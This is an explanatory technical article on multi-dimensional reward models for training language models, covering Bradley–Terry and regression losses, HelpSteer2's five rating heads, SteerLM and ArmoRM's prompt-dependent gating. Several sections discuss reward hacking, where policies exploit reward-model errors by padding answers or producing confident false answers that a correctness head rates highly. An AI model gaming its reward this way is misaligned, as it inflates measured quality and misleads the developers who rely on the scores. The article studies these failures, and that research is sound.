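# Multi-dimensional reward models and per-criterion rewards for training language models

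## Reward models, policies and scores on several criteria

A reward model is a program, usually a large language model, that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number rating the response. Developers use that number to train another language model, so any quality the number does not reflect goes unrewarded. A multi-dimensional reward model returns several numbers, one for each quality, such as accuracy, clarity or helpfulness, and the developer must decide how each one counts.

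After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model only continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps that turn it into an assistant. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to fit a reward model, which scores answers. Last, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. In this last step the language model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For each prompt x, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response y.

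### Two ways to train a reward model

Most preference data consists of comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these marks into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of the chosen response y_c beating the rejected response y_r depends only on the gap between their strengths:

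$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$L_{BT} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the model scores a pair in the right order with a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31. The same gap in the wrong order gives a loss of 1.31, so the largest corrections come from the pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. The reward model consists of a language model, called the backbone, and a reward head, which is a small linear layer that turns the backbone's internal representation of the whole text into one score.

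This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a Bradley–Terry score of 3 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

The alternative is regression on absolute ratings. Annotators rate each response separately on a fixed scale, and the reward model learns to predict the rating s by minimising the squared error:

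$$L_{reg} = \lVert R(x,y) - s \rVert^2$$

Here s can be one rating or a list of K ratings, in which case the head has K outputs. A predicted 3 now means that annotators would have rated the response about 3.

Ratings are coarse, though. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia had annotators both rate and compare the same pairs of responses. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases. This coarseness did little harm on RewardBench, a benchmark that counts how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Regression on the helpfulness rating reached 93.0, compared with 91.5 for plain Bradley–Terry training and 92.7 for a Bradley–Terry variant that gives strong preferences more weight. Such small differences on one benchmark are a poor reason to choose either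 loss. For a developer who wants several criteria, a stronger reason to use regression is that it puts each criterion on a known scale.

Neither loss can correct errors in the labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an annotator may reward confidence in a wrong answer. A single score then mixes tone with accuracy in proportions that nobody chose. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) report that one open reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence made false by changing "superposition" to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the false sentence. They also tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs where the wrong response had the more attractive style, and even leading models averaged 46.6% accuracy, slightly worse than chance.

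### Training the policy

With a reward model in hand, developers look for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{ref}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, which is based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model it started from. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. The constant β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1, so with β = 1 an extra point of reward makes a response about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

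No one can compute that policy directly because there are too many possible responses. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approaches it in small steps. The policy writes a response, and a second network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect. The difference between the actual and expected reward is called the advantage. PPO makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it clips each update to keep any single batch from changing the policy too much.

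Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value function, which saves the memory of a further large network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result serves as the advantage. (Where there are several rewards, a developer can normalise each one separately or only their sum, and the results differ.)

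Best-of-n samples n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. The distribution of the kept responses still has a KL distance from the policy of log n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.8 at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

### Reward hacking and the gold reward

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimised against it drifts towards outputs that the model scores wrongly. Reward hacking is a rise in measured reward without a rise in what the reward should measure. To detect it, researchers use a gold reward, a stronger scorer that they keep out of the policy's training and use only to check whether a gain is real.

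Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built the standard experiment at OpenAI. A reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human annotators and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the large model. The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that best-of-n follows

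$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty). The curve peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the entire gain is gone. Reinforcement learning follows a gentler curve, d(α − β log d), and uses up far more KL on the way.

In their PPO runs, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the initial policy but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score resembled that of stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

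How far a policy can safely be optimized against a reward model depends on the amount of preference data, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. This law closely fit the paper's experiments (R² between 97% and 99%), which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by about 2.3 units.

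They tested only single scores. Something similar may plausibly hold for each criterion separately, though I think it would probably be wrong to assume so. If it does, having too little data becomes a worry for multi-dimensional rewards, because good ratings on several attributes are much harder to collect than plain comparisons.

### Several scores at once

A multi-dimensional reward replaces the single number with a vector of K scores:

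$$r(x,y) = \big(r_1(x,y),\, r_2(x,y),\, \dots,\, r_K(x,y)\big)$$

The scores can come from several heads on one backbone. A single pass through the network then yields all K scores, but the heads share a representation, so training one changes the input to the others. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train a Bradley–Terry head and a set of attribute heads together and treat the sharing as a benefit. They prove that, if the two kinds of label broadly agree, a high score from the Bradley–Terry head implies a lower bound on the average attribute score. The same result is a reason for caution if a developer wants an accuracy score that stays low when a response is merely pleasant.

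Separate reward models don't share a representation, but each needs its own full forward pass. They can also differ in quality. Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of a single-score model and a separately trained attribute model, and the pair did worse in best-of-n sampling than a single-score model alone. They attributed this to the attribute model being weaker.

The remaining source needs no reward head. A developer can prompt an existing language model to grade one criterion or a whole written checklist of them (a rubric), and an ordinary program can check some criteria. Liu and colleagues used unit tests to separate correct code from incorrect code, and checked mathematics against known answers. It is hard to pass these checks with incorrect work, but they can't measure clarity. Language models used as judges can grade almost any criterion, but Lambert reports that they tend to score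 lower than trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

How developers use the vector varies just as much. Some train heads to predict dimensions such as accuracy or verbosity, but train the policy on one overall score. Predicting the dimensions may still improve the backbone or help a person read the result. Others subtract a penalty for length or flattery from the main reward. Others give the dimensions different weights, most often in a weighted sum, with weights that are fixed or depend on the prompt (gating).

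### One choice among three responses

Suppose a policy produces three responses to a question, and each response gets separate scores for accuracy, clarity and helpfulness. Response A is accurate but hard to read, B is decent on all three criteria, and C is pleasant but mostly wrong.

| Rule | A (4, 1, 3) | B (3, 4, 3) | C (1, 4, 4) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8 | 10 | 9 | B |
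| Accuracy weighted 5 to 1 | 24 | 22 | 13 | A |
| Accuracy ignored | 4 | 7 | 8 | C |
| Equal weights, accuracy at least 2 | 8 | 10 | excluded | B |
| Product of the scores | 12 | 36 | 16 | B |

Any of the three responses can win with the same scores, depending on the rule used to combine them. With the other two weights at 1, C wins when the weight on accuracy is below 0.5, B wins between 0.5 and 3, and A wins above 3. The minimum accuracy score does not change the winner under equal weights. When the weight on accuracy is 0, however, it excludes C, which would otherwise win, and B beats A by 7 to 4. Penalties can also have unintended effects. If B is the longest response and loses 3 points for length, its total under equal weights falls to 7, and C wins despite being the least accurate of the three.

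Training also uses the scores of the losing responses. Under GRPO with equal weights, the advantages of A, B and C are −1.22, +1.22 and 0, so the update makes A less likely. With accuracy weighted 5 to 1, the advantages are +0.91, +0.49 and −1.39, so the update makes A more likely and C less likely.

Unlike weighted sums, minimums and products also require scores with a fixed zero. Adding 3 to every clarity score doesn't change the order under any weighted sum, but the products become 48, 63 and 28, and A overtakes C. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so multiplying them or setting a minimum of 2 makes sense only after calibration. Scores from regression on ratings have a scale from the start.

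All three responses are on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no criterion can improve without another getting worse. A response with (3, 3, 3) would not be on the front, because B matches or beats it on every criterion. Choosing the response with the highest weighted sum, with positive weights, always gives one on the front, but it can miss some responses on it whatever the weights. For example, if three responses score (5, 1), (2, 3) and (1, 5) on two criteria, no choice of weights gives the middle one the highest sum, although it is on the front and has the highest product.

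### What to ask of a separate score

A score labelled "accuracy" may measure something else. The dimensions are separate only if the accuracy score falls when a response becomes false and stays the same when it just becomes longer or friendlier. A high correlation between two scores does not prove that they measure the same thing, because accurate answers are often more helpful. Pairs that differ in only one quality, like the sentences about Schrödinger's cat, are better evidence.

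A reward model that ranks finished responses well can still fail when a policy is trained against it, because the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Checking whether the policy changed as intended therefore requires people, a program or a gold reward to judge the trained policy itself. A gold reward can also be wrong, since one that favours long answers will give a higher score to a policy that has only become wordier.

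Going from B to A raises accuracy by one point and lowers clarity by three, which is a move along the Pareto front and may or may not be worthwhile. A method that produced (4, 4, 3) would have pushed the front outwards. Readers can't distinguish these two outcomes if an experiment reports only the criterion it was meant to raise.

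## Predicting five ratings with five heads: the HelpSteer2 reward models

One way to get separate scores is to have people rate each quality and train one head on each rating. Nvidia released the HelpSteer2 dataset for this purpose (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). It contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. ArmoRM, a reward model with nineteen heads, learned partly from Nvidia's first dataset of this kind, and Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer2 for the attribute heads of their joint model.

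### What the annotators rated

The five attributes come from that first dataset. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) define correctness as including all relevant facts without errors, coherence as consistent and clear expression, complexity as intellectual depth, and verbosity as the amount of detail. A true answer can therefore lose points on correctness for leaving something out.

Over 95% of the prompts in HelpSteer2 came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users shared their conversations. The team removed prompts that contained code because the annotators had no expertise in it. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best, then dropped the prompts on which annotators still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the data. In total,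 it discarded about half of the annotations it had collected.

The agreement figures below are weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Attribute | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Agreement | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
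| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Some of this agreement comes from the filtering. Kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 in the first round, rose to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and quality control, and reached 0.791 only after the team dropped the disputed prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) compared each annotator with the others and estimated the reliability of a single rating at 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.26 for coherence. Most responses were close to the maximum for coherence, which left few real differences for annotators to agree on or for a head to learn from.

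### One layer with five outputs

Together the five heads form one linear layer, which reads the backbone's representation h at the end of the response and computes one number for each attribute k:

$$\hat r_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

w_k and b_k are the weights and constant of head k. Training minimises the sum of squared errors over all five ratings. If annotators gave a response 3 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity, and the model predicts 2.5 and 2, the helpfulness error adds 0.25 to the sum and the verbosity error adds 1. Training uses both errors to update the shared backbone as well as the heads.

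Wang and colleagues argue that predicting verbosity as a separate rating helps a reward model distinguish length from quality. A model trained only on which response people preferred may learn that long answers are good, since longer answers are more helpful on average. The argument is plausible, but their benchmark results don't isolate the effect of predicting verbosity. On RewardBench, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters reached 88.8 after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1 after training on the first HelpSteer. Both datasets have the same five attributes, so the number of heads cannot explain the gap. Better responses and more careful annotation are more likely causes. A larger backbone raised the score further, to 92.0 for the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which led the benchmark in June 2024.

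### What a correlation of 0.943 does to steering

With separate heads, a developer can in principle ask for more correctness and less of something else. The ratings leave little room for this. Let H be helpfulness and C correctness, with the same standard deviation and a correlation of ρ. The correlation between H and an equal mix of the two is

$$\mathrm{corr}\!\left(H, \tfrac{H+C}{2}\right) = \frac{1+\rho}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

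With ρ = 0.943 this is 0.986. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, moving half the weight from helpfulness to correctness would reverse the order of about one pair of responses in nineteen, and moving all of it would reverse about one in nine. Real ratings are whole numbers or close to them and bunch near the top, so these figures are rough.

Wang and colleagues attribute the close correlation between helpfulness and correctness to the stronger models that wrote the responses. When nearly every response is coherent, factual accuracy determines which ones are helpful. This explanation is consistent with the lower correlation of 0.853 in the first HelpSteer dataset, where a weaker model wrote the responses.

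The annotators may have contributed too. The same person gave all five ratings, and someone who missed an error would probably have rated both correctness and helpfulness too high. The reliability figures suggest that this happened. For the three annotators kept for each response, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the reliability of one helpfulness rating at 0.78, which implies about 0.91 for an average of three. Suppose correctness is equally reliable and the errors in the two ratings are unrelated. Then the two averages could not correlate above about 0.91, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same quality. The actual figure is 0.943, so the errors probably overlap. (The filtering complicates this calculation, and the margin is small.)

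None of this shows that the two qualities are inseparable in general. During training, a policy can start producing responses unlike those in the dataset, such as ones that are pleasant but useless, or confident but wrong. Separate scores would be most useful for these responses, but the annotators rated few of them, so the heads had little data from which to learn the difference.

### The score used for training

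To train policies, the team combined three of the five outputs into what it called a goodness score:

$$G = 0.65\,\text{helpfulness} + 0.8\,\text{correctness} + 0.45\,\text{coherence}$$

Complexity and verbosity have zero weight. The team chose the weights that best separated better responses from worse ones on RewardBench prompts, rather than basing them on how much correctness should matter to users.

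An accurate but badly organised answer might be rated 4 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 2 for coherence, which gives it a score of 2.60 + 3.20 + 0.90 = 6.70. Another answer to the same question that reads well but contains a mistake might be rated 3, 3 and 4, which gives it a lower score of 1.95 + 2.40 + 1.80 = 6.15. Moving all the weight on correctness to helpfulness, so that helpfulness has a weight of 1.45 and correctness has none, would leave both scores unchanged, because each answer's helpfulness rating equals its correctness rating.

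The weights on helpfulness and correctness matter when the two ratings differ. If annotators had given the second answer 4 for helpfulness despite its mistake, it would win by 6.80 to 6.70. If the weights were 1.45 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness, it would win by more, 7.60 to 6.70. If they were 0 for helpfulness and 1.45 for correctness, it would lose by 6.15 to 6.70. Such cases are uncommon because the two ratings have a correlation of 0.943.

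Adding coherence changes the ranking only slightly. The published spreads and correlations imply that G, the sum of the three scores the developers trained on, correlates with helpfulness alone at 0.95 or more when computed from the human ratings. This holds whatever the unreported correlation between correctness and coherence is.

### Three ways to train the policy

Wang and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of the same size in three ways. The common reference point was a Llama 3 model they had fine-tuned on about 100,000 conversations.

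Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. It needs no reward model during the update. The first round used 7,221 pairs, in which the chosen response had the higher human rating for helpfulness. In the second round, the policy wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the responses with the highest and lowest goodness scores for each prompt formed a new pair. PPO used the goodness score as its reward, after the team subtracted the mean score of the HelpSteer2 responses and divided by their standard deviation.

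SteerLM instead makes the desired ratings part of the policy's input. The reward model first rates the responses in the fine-tuning conversations on all five attributes. The policy then trains on those conversations with the ratings placed alongside each prompt, so it learns what a response with, for example, high correctness and moderate verbosity tends to look like. When people use the model, they specify the ratings they want. The team asked for 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 on complexity and verbosity.

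Ordinary SteerLM never checks whether the resulting response earns the requested ratings. SteerLM 2.0 adds that check. For a prompt x and target ratings a, Bayes' rule gives the ideal distribution over responses y:

$$P(y \mid a, x) \;\propto\; P(a \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)$$

The last factor is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives the response without any target ratings, and the other is the probability that the response has the target ratings. The reward model predicts one number per attribute, not a probability, so the team turned each prediction into a beta distribution, a bell-like curve on a bounded scale. A predicted rating of 3 becomes a curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.35.

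The policy then generates ten responses to a prompt. Each response's weight is its probability under the ideal distribution divided by its probability under the model that generated it, rescaled so that the ten weights sum to 1. Training makes a response more likely when this weight is higher than the one computed the same way from the current policy, and less likely when it is lower.

Of the three methods, only SteerLM kept all five scores separate during training. But the team sampled with a single set of targets, so the comparison could not show whether setting the verbosity target to 1 shortens answers without changing their correctness.

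| Policy | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 7.96 | 0.6025 | 32.87 | 39.6 | 1,514 |
| DPO, first round | 8.04 | 0.6321 | 30.70 | 41.8 | 1,532 |
| DPO, second round | 8.09 | 0.6328 | 29.17 | 42.5 | 1,492 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.5629 | 33.17 | 39.9 | 1,497 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.5919 | 31.10 | 39.3 | 1,444 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.5913 | 29.93 | 39.1 | 1,472 |

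MT-Bench has 80 questions with follow-ups, and a GPT-4 model grades the answers from 1 to 10. The version of TruthfulQA used here measures how much probability a model gives to the true options in a multiple-choice question. AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length, and Arena Hard also test helpfulness.

SteerLM 2.0 has the best MT-Bench score, but the team also used MT-Bench to choose checkpoints, which tends to inflate the trained models' scores on it. On the other three benchmarks, SteerLM 2.0 scored slightly below the fine-tuned model. DPO did best on TruthfulQA and Arena Hard, although the Arena Hard differences are within the reported uncertainty.

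### Why did truthfulness fall under PPO?

The PPO result casts the most doubt on the idea of a correctness reward. Although correctness had the largest weight in the goodness score, TruthfulQA fell from 0.6025 to 0.5629, while MT-Bench rose from 7.96 to 8.13. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO made the policy worse at multiple-choice questions because the HelpSteer2 prompts contain too few of them.

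Given the DPO results, a shortage of multiple-choice questions can be only part of the cause. The first round of DPO also trained on HelpSteer2 prompts, and TruthfulQA rose to 0.6321. The second round chose its pairs with the same goodness score as PPO and kept that gain. PPO might still be more sensitive to the shortage, because it trains on responses the policy currently generates, while the first DPO round used fixed responses that people had rated.

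Another possibility is reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce false answers that the correctness head rates highly. The average length hardly changed, so the policy did not simply learn to write more. Separating these explanations would require adding multiple-choice prompts to the PPO run and having people check whether the policy's written answers are true, and the comparison includes neither test. It also has no PPO run on the helpfulness head alone, so it cannot show what the other two heads changed.

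### Does the correctness head detect errors?

RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style separately from correctness, provides a direct test of the heads. Liu and colleagues plotted the correctness and verbosity scores that Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave to short and long versions of correct and incorrect responses. If the heads were separate, the plot would show four groups, with correct answers to the right of incorrect ones and long answers above short ones.

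The correctness scores separated right from wrong responses only for safety prompts, where one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, or one answers a harmless question and the other refuses. In mathematics and code, the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily. The plot has no separate accuracy figure for the correctness head, but the whole model was 59.8% accurate in mathematics and 59.4% in code, where guessing gives 50%, and 87.5% accurate in safety.

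The result for code is unsurprising because the team had removed code from the prompts. More generally, a head trained on human ratings can detect only the kinds of error the raters noticed.

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was less swayed by style than some other reward models. When the wrong answer had the more attractive style, it chose correctly 56.1% of the time, 9.5 percentage points more than Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a single-score model that did slightly better overall. The separate verbosity head may have helped, but Nemotron is also more than forty times larger and was trained on different data, so this comparison can't show whether it did.

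### Comparing scores across prompts

Wang and colleagues also claim an advantage for regression that is unrelated to the number of heads. Bradley–Terry scores are only relative, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 2 on another. They argue that with regression on ratings, the response that scores 4 is better. This matters little when choosing among responses to one prompt, but a great deal when filtering a large dataset for the best responses overall.

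Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the claim with small Qwen3 models, trained in matched runs on the same 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2. Each model scored four responses to each of 378 prompts from the first HelpSteer, and the researchers kept the 30% with the highest scores. For the 1.7-billion-parameter models, the kept responses had a mean human rating of 3.22 after regression on helpfulness and 3.04 after Bradley–Terry training. Random selection would have given 2.83, and perfect selection 3.73. Within single prompts, the two models were about equally accurate (68.1% and 66.8%), so regression's advantage came mostly from comparing responses across prompts.

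To narrow down the cause, the researchers ran a control that preserved the rating difference between the two responses in each pair but shuffled the pairs' average ratings among the prompts. The mean rating of the kept responses fell to 3.14, so correct averages account for 0.08 of regression's 0.18-point advantage over Bradley–Terry. Something else about regression accounts for the rest.

Regression helps, but it does not produce a fixed scale. For each of six released reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found the score that would keep 30% of the responses in one half of their HelpSteer prompts, then applied that cut-off to the other half and to HelpSteer2. The cut-offs kept between 26% and 35% of responses in the other half. On HelpSteer2, they kept between 53% and 61% for the three models with heads trained on ratings, and between 32% and 50% for the three models trained on comparisons,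 so the latter transferred better. HelpSteer2 ratings are more spread out, and the dataset may contain more excellent responses, which could explain part of the increase.

The labels themselves may not support such comparisons. HelpSteer2 annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, and the team wanted a much better response to receive a much higher rating. This encourages annotators to rate the responses relative to each other. Almost none of the variation in HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings is between prompts, compared with about a quarter in the first HelpSteer, where annotators rated each response independently. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski caution that the datasets also differ in their responses and annotators, so the rating procedure may not explain the difference.

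By contrast, about 64% of the variation in HelpSteer2's complexity ratings lies between prompts, so these ratings depend more on the question than on the answer. A complexity head trained on them is less useful for choosing between a simple and a sophisticated answer to the same question.

Nvidia's later Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward combines Bradley–Terry training with regression on HelpSteer2 ratings, according to the model card that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski consulted. They compared seventeen models on HelpSteer2 responses, and this one had the lowest share of score variation between prompts, at 27%, though the human ratings had essentially none. On the first HelpSteer dataset, the share was 57% for the model and 26% for the human ratings.

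## Nineteen heads with weights that depend on the prompt: ArmoRM

Nvidia's goodness score uses the same three weights for every prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 19 heads. A small network sets the weight of each head's score based on the prompt. (Haoxiang Wang led this work, while Zhilin Wang led the HelpSteer papers.) The researchers wanted people to be able to see why a response scores well. If 60% of a score came from length, a developer could notice this and correct it.

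### Nineteen regressions on a frozen backbone

ArmoRM's backbone is an existing Bradley–Terry reward model built on Llama-3 8B. The team froze the backbone, so training ArmoRM doesn't change the representation the heads take as input. The team fitted each linear head to ratings from one or more of eight datasets.

| Dataset | Examples | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
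| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | safety |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | one general score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | a judge model's score |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | none of its own (adds to UltraFeedback's instruction following) |

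The datasets use different scales, so the team converted all ratings to a range from 0 to 1. For safety labels, "safe" became 1 and "unsafe" became 0. No response has all 19 ratings, so the loss skips the missing ones. Helpfulness appears twice because HelpSteer and UltraFeedback had different raters. About 200 people in the United States rated HelpSteer, whereas GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback with different instructions.

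Because the backbone is frozen, minimizing the total squared error amounts to 19 separate regressions. An error in predicting verbosity therefore can't change the correctness score, although it can in the HelpSteer2 models. Training also takes little compute, since the team computed each response's representation once, saved it and fitted the heads on a CPU.

A linear head is limited to information that the frozen backbone already represents linearly, and the backbone learned its representation to predict a single overall preference. A developer can use more powerful heads without unfreezing the backbone. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which scores research questions, uses a small transformer as the head for each quality and reports better results than with simpler heads.

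### Choosing the weights

ArmoRM's final score is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y), \qquad g_i(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_i g_i(x) = 1$$

Here r_i' is the score from head i after a correction for verbosity, and g_i(x) is the weight the gating network gives it. The gating network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and takes as input the backbone's representation at the last token of the prompt. This representation does not depend on the response, because the backbone processes text from left to right. The pass that scores the response also produces this representation, with no extra computation.

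The gate learns from roughly a million preference pairs in ten datasets, without labels marking which prompts are dangerous or mathematical. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss on β(R_c − R_r), the scaled gap between the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses. Only the gate and the scaling factor β change during this stage. β starts at 100 because ratings between 0 and 1 produce small gaps. With β = 100, a gap of 0.02 means an 88% chance that the chosen response wins, compared with 50.5% without scaling.

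An invented example with two heads and two prompts shows why the weights should vary. The first prompt is a request for dangerous instructions, and the second is a mathematics problem.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Total, safety weight 0.05 | Total, safety weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request: complies | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Dangerous request: refuses and explains | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
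| Mathematics: correct solution | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Mathematics: solution with a slip | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The refusal scores higher only if the weight on safety is above 0.5, and the correct solution scores higher only if that weight is below 0.4, so no fixed weight gets both right. The safety head was trained only on BeaverTails, a dataset for teaching models which responses are safe. A small difference in safety scores between two math solutions is therefore mostly noise, and it helps that the gate ignores it.

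However, the gate sets the weights without using the response. If someone asks how to clean a bathtub, a response might recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. Its low safety score will hardly count if the gate has learned to put little weight on safety for cleaning questions. Varying the weights also makes scores harder to compare across prompts, because a 0.8 on a mathematics problem and a 0.8 on a dangerous request weight qualities differently. ArmoRM therefore loses part of regression's advantage in filtering large datasets.

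### Correcting for verbosity

Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity. The gate can't offset this by itself, because its weights are never negative. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the HelpSteer verbosity score from each score before weighting:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{verbose}$$

They choose each λ_i so that the corrected score has zero correlation with the verbosity score on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. With Pearson correlation, the usual measure of a linear relationship, this gives a simple formula:

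$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i - \lambda_i r_{verbose},\, r_{verbose}) = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \lambda_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_{verbose})}{\mathrm{Var}(r_{verbose})}$$

If both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, λ_i equals their correlation. Suppose helpfulness and verbosity correlate at 0.6, so λ = 0.6. A long answer with 1.0 for helpfulness and 2.0 for verbosity drops to 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2. A short answer with 0.5 for helpfulness and −0.5 for verbosity rises to 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and now ranks higher. The correction removes 36% of the variance in helpfulness. Some of that variance may reflect real quality, since a complete answer often needs more words.

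The team actually used Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values. Subtracting verbosity changes the ranks, so λ has no equally simple formula.

The correction adds −Σ g_iλ_i to the verbosity score's coefficient, a penalty that doesn't appear among the gate's outputs. Anyone explaining a score should therefore use the final coefficients, which combine the gate's weights with the correction, and not the raw weights. The model card, RLHFlow's *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, gives code for these final coefficients.

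Zero correlation on UltraFeedback does not guarantee zero correlation on the responses of a policy in training. Suppose the policy learns a kind of padding that the helpfulness head scores highly, and the correlation between the uncorrected helpfulness score and the verbosity score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while their standard deviations stay at 1. With λ still at 0.6, the covariance between the corrected score and verbosity is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The variance of the corrected score is 1 + 0.36 − 0.96 = 0.40, so the correlation is 0.2/√0.40, or about 0.32, and the reward would again favor padding. If the correlation between the uncorrected scores instead fell to 0.4, the corrected one would be −0.21, and the reward would discourage useful detail.

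Even on the reference data, the correlation with verbosity is zero only on average over all prompts. Verbosity could raise the corrected score on some kinds of prompt and lower it on others, and a policy could learn to pad its answers only where this helps. It could also add words without raising the verbosity head's score, since that head predicts a human rating and doesn't count words. ArmoRM applies its correction to heads that are already trained, while other methods remove the effect of length during reward-model training.

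### What the benchmark gain shows

| RewardBench category | ArmoRM with gating, 8B | Bradley–Terry, Llama-3 8B | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 89.0 | 83.6 | 89.3 | 84.2 |
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 | 95.8 | 95.3 |
| Chat Hard | 76.8 | 65.1 | 87.1 | 74.3 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 | 91.5 | 87.2 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 | 93.7 | 86.9 |
| Prior sets | 74.3 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 70.9 |

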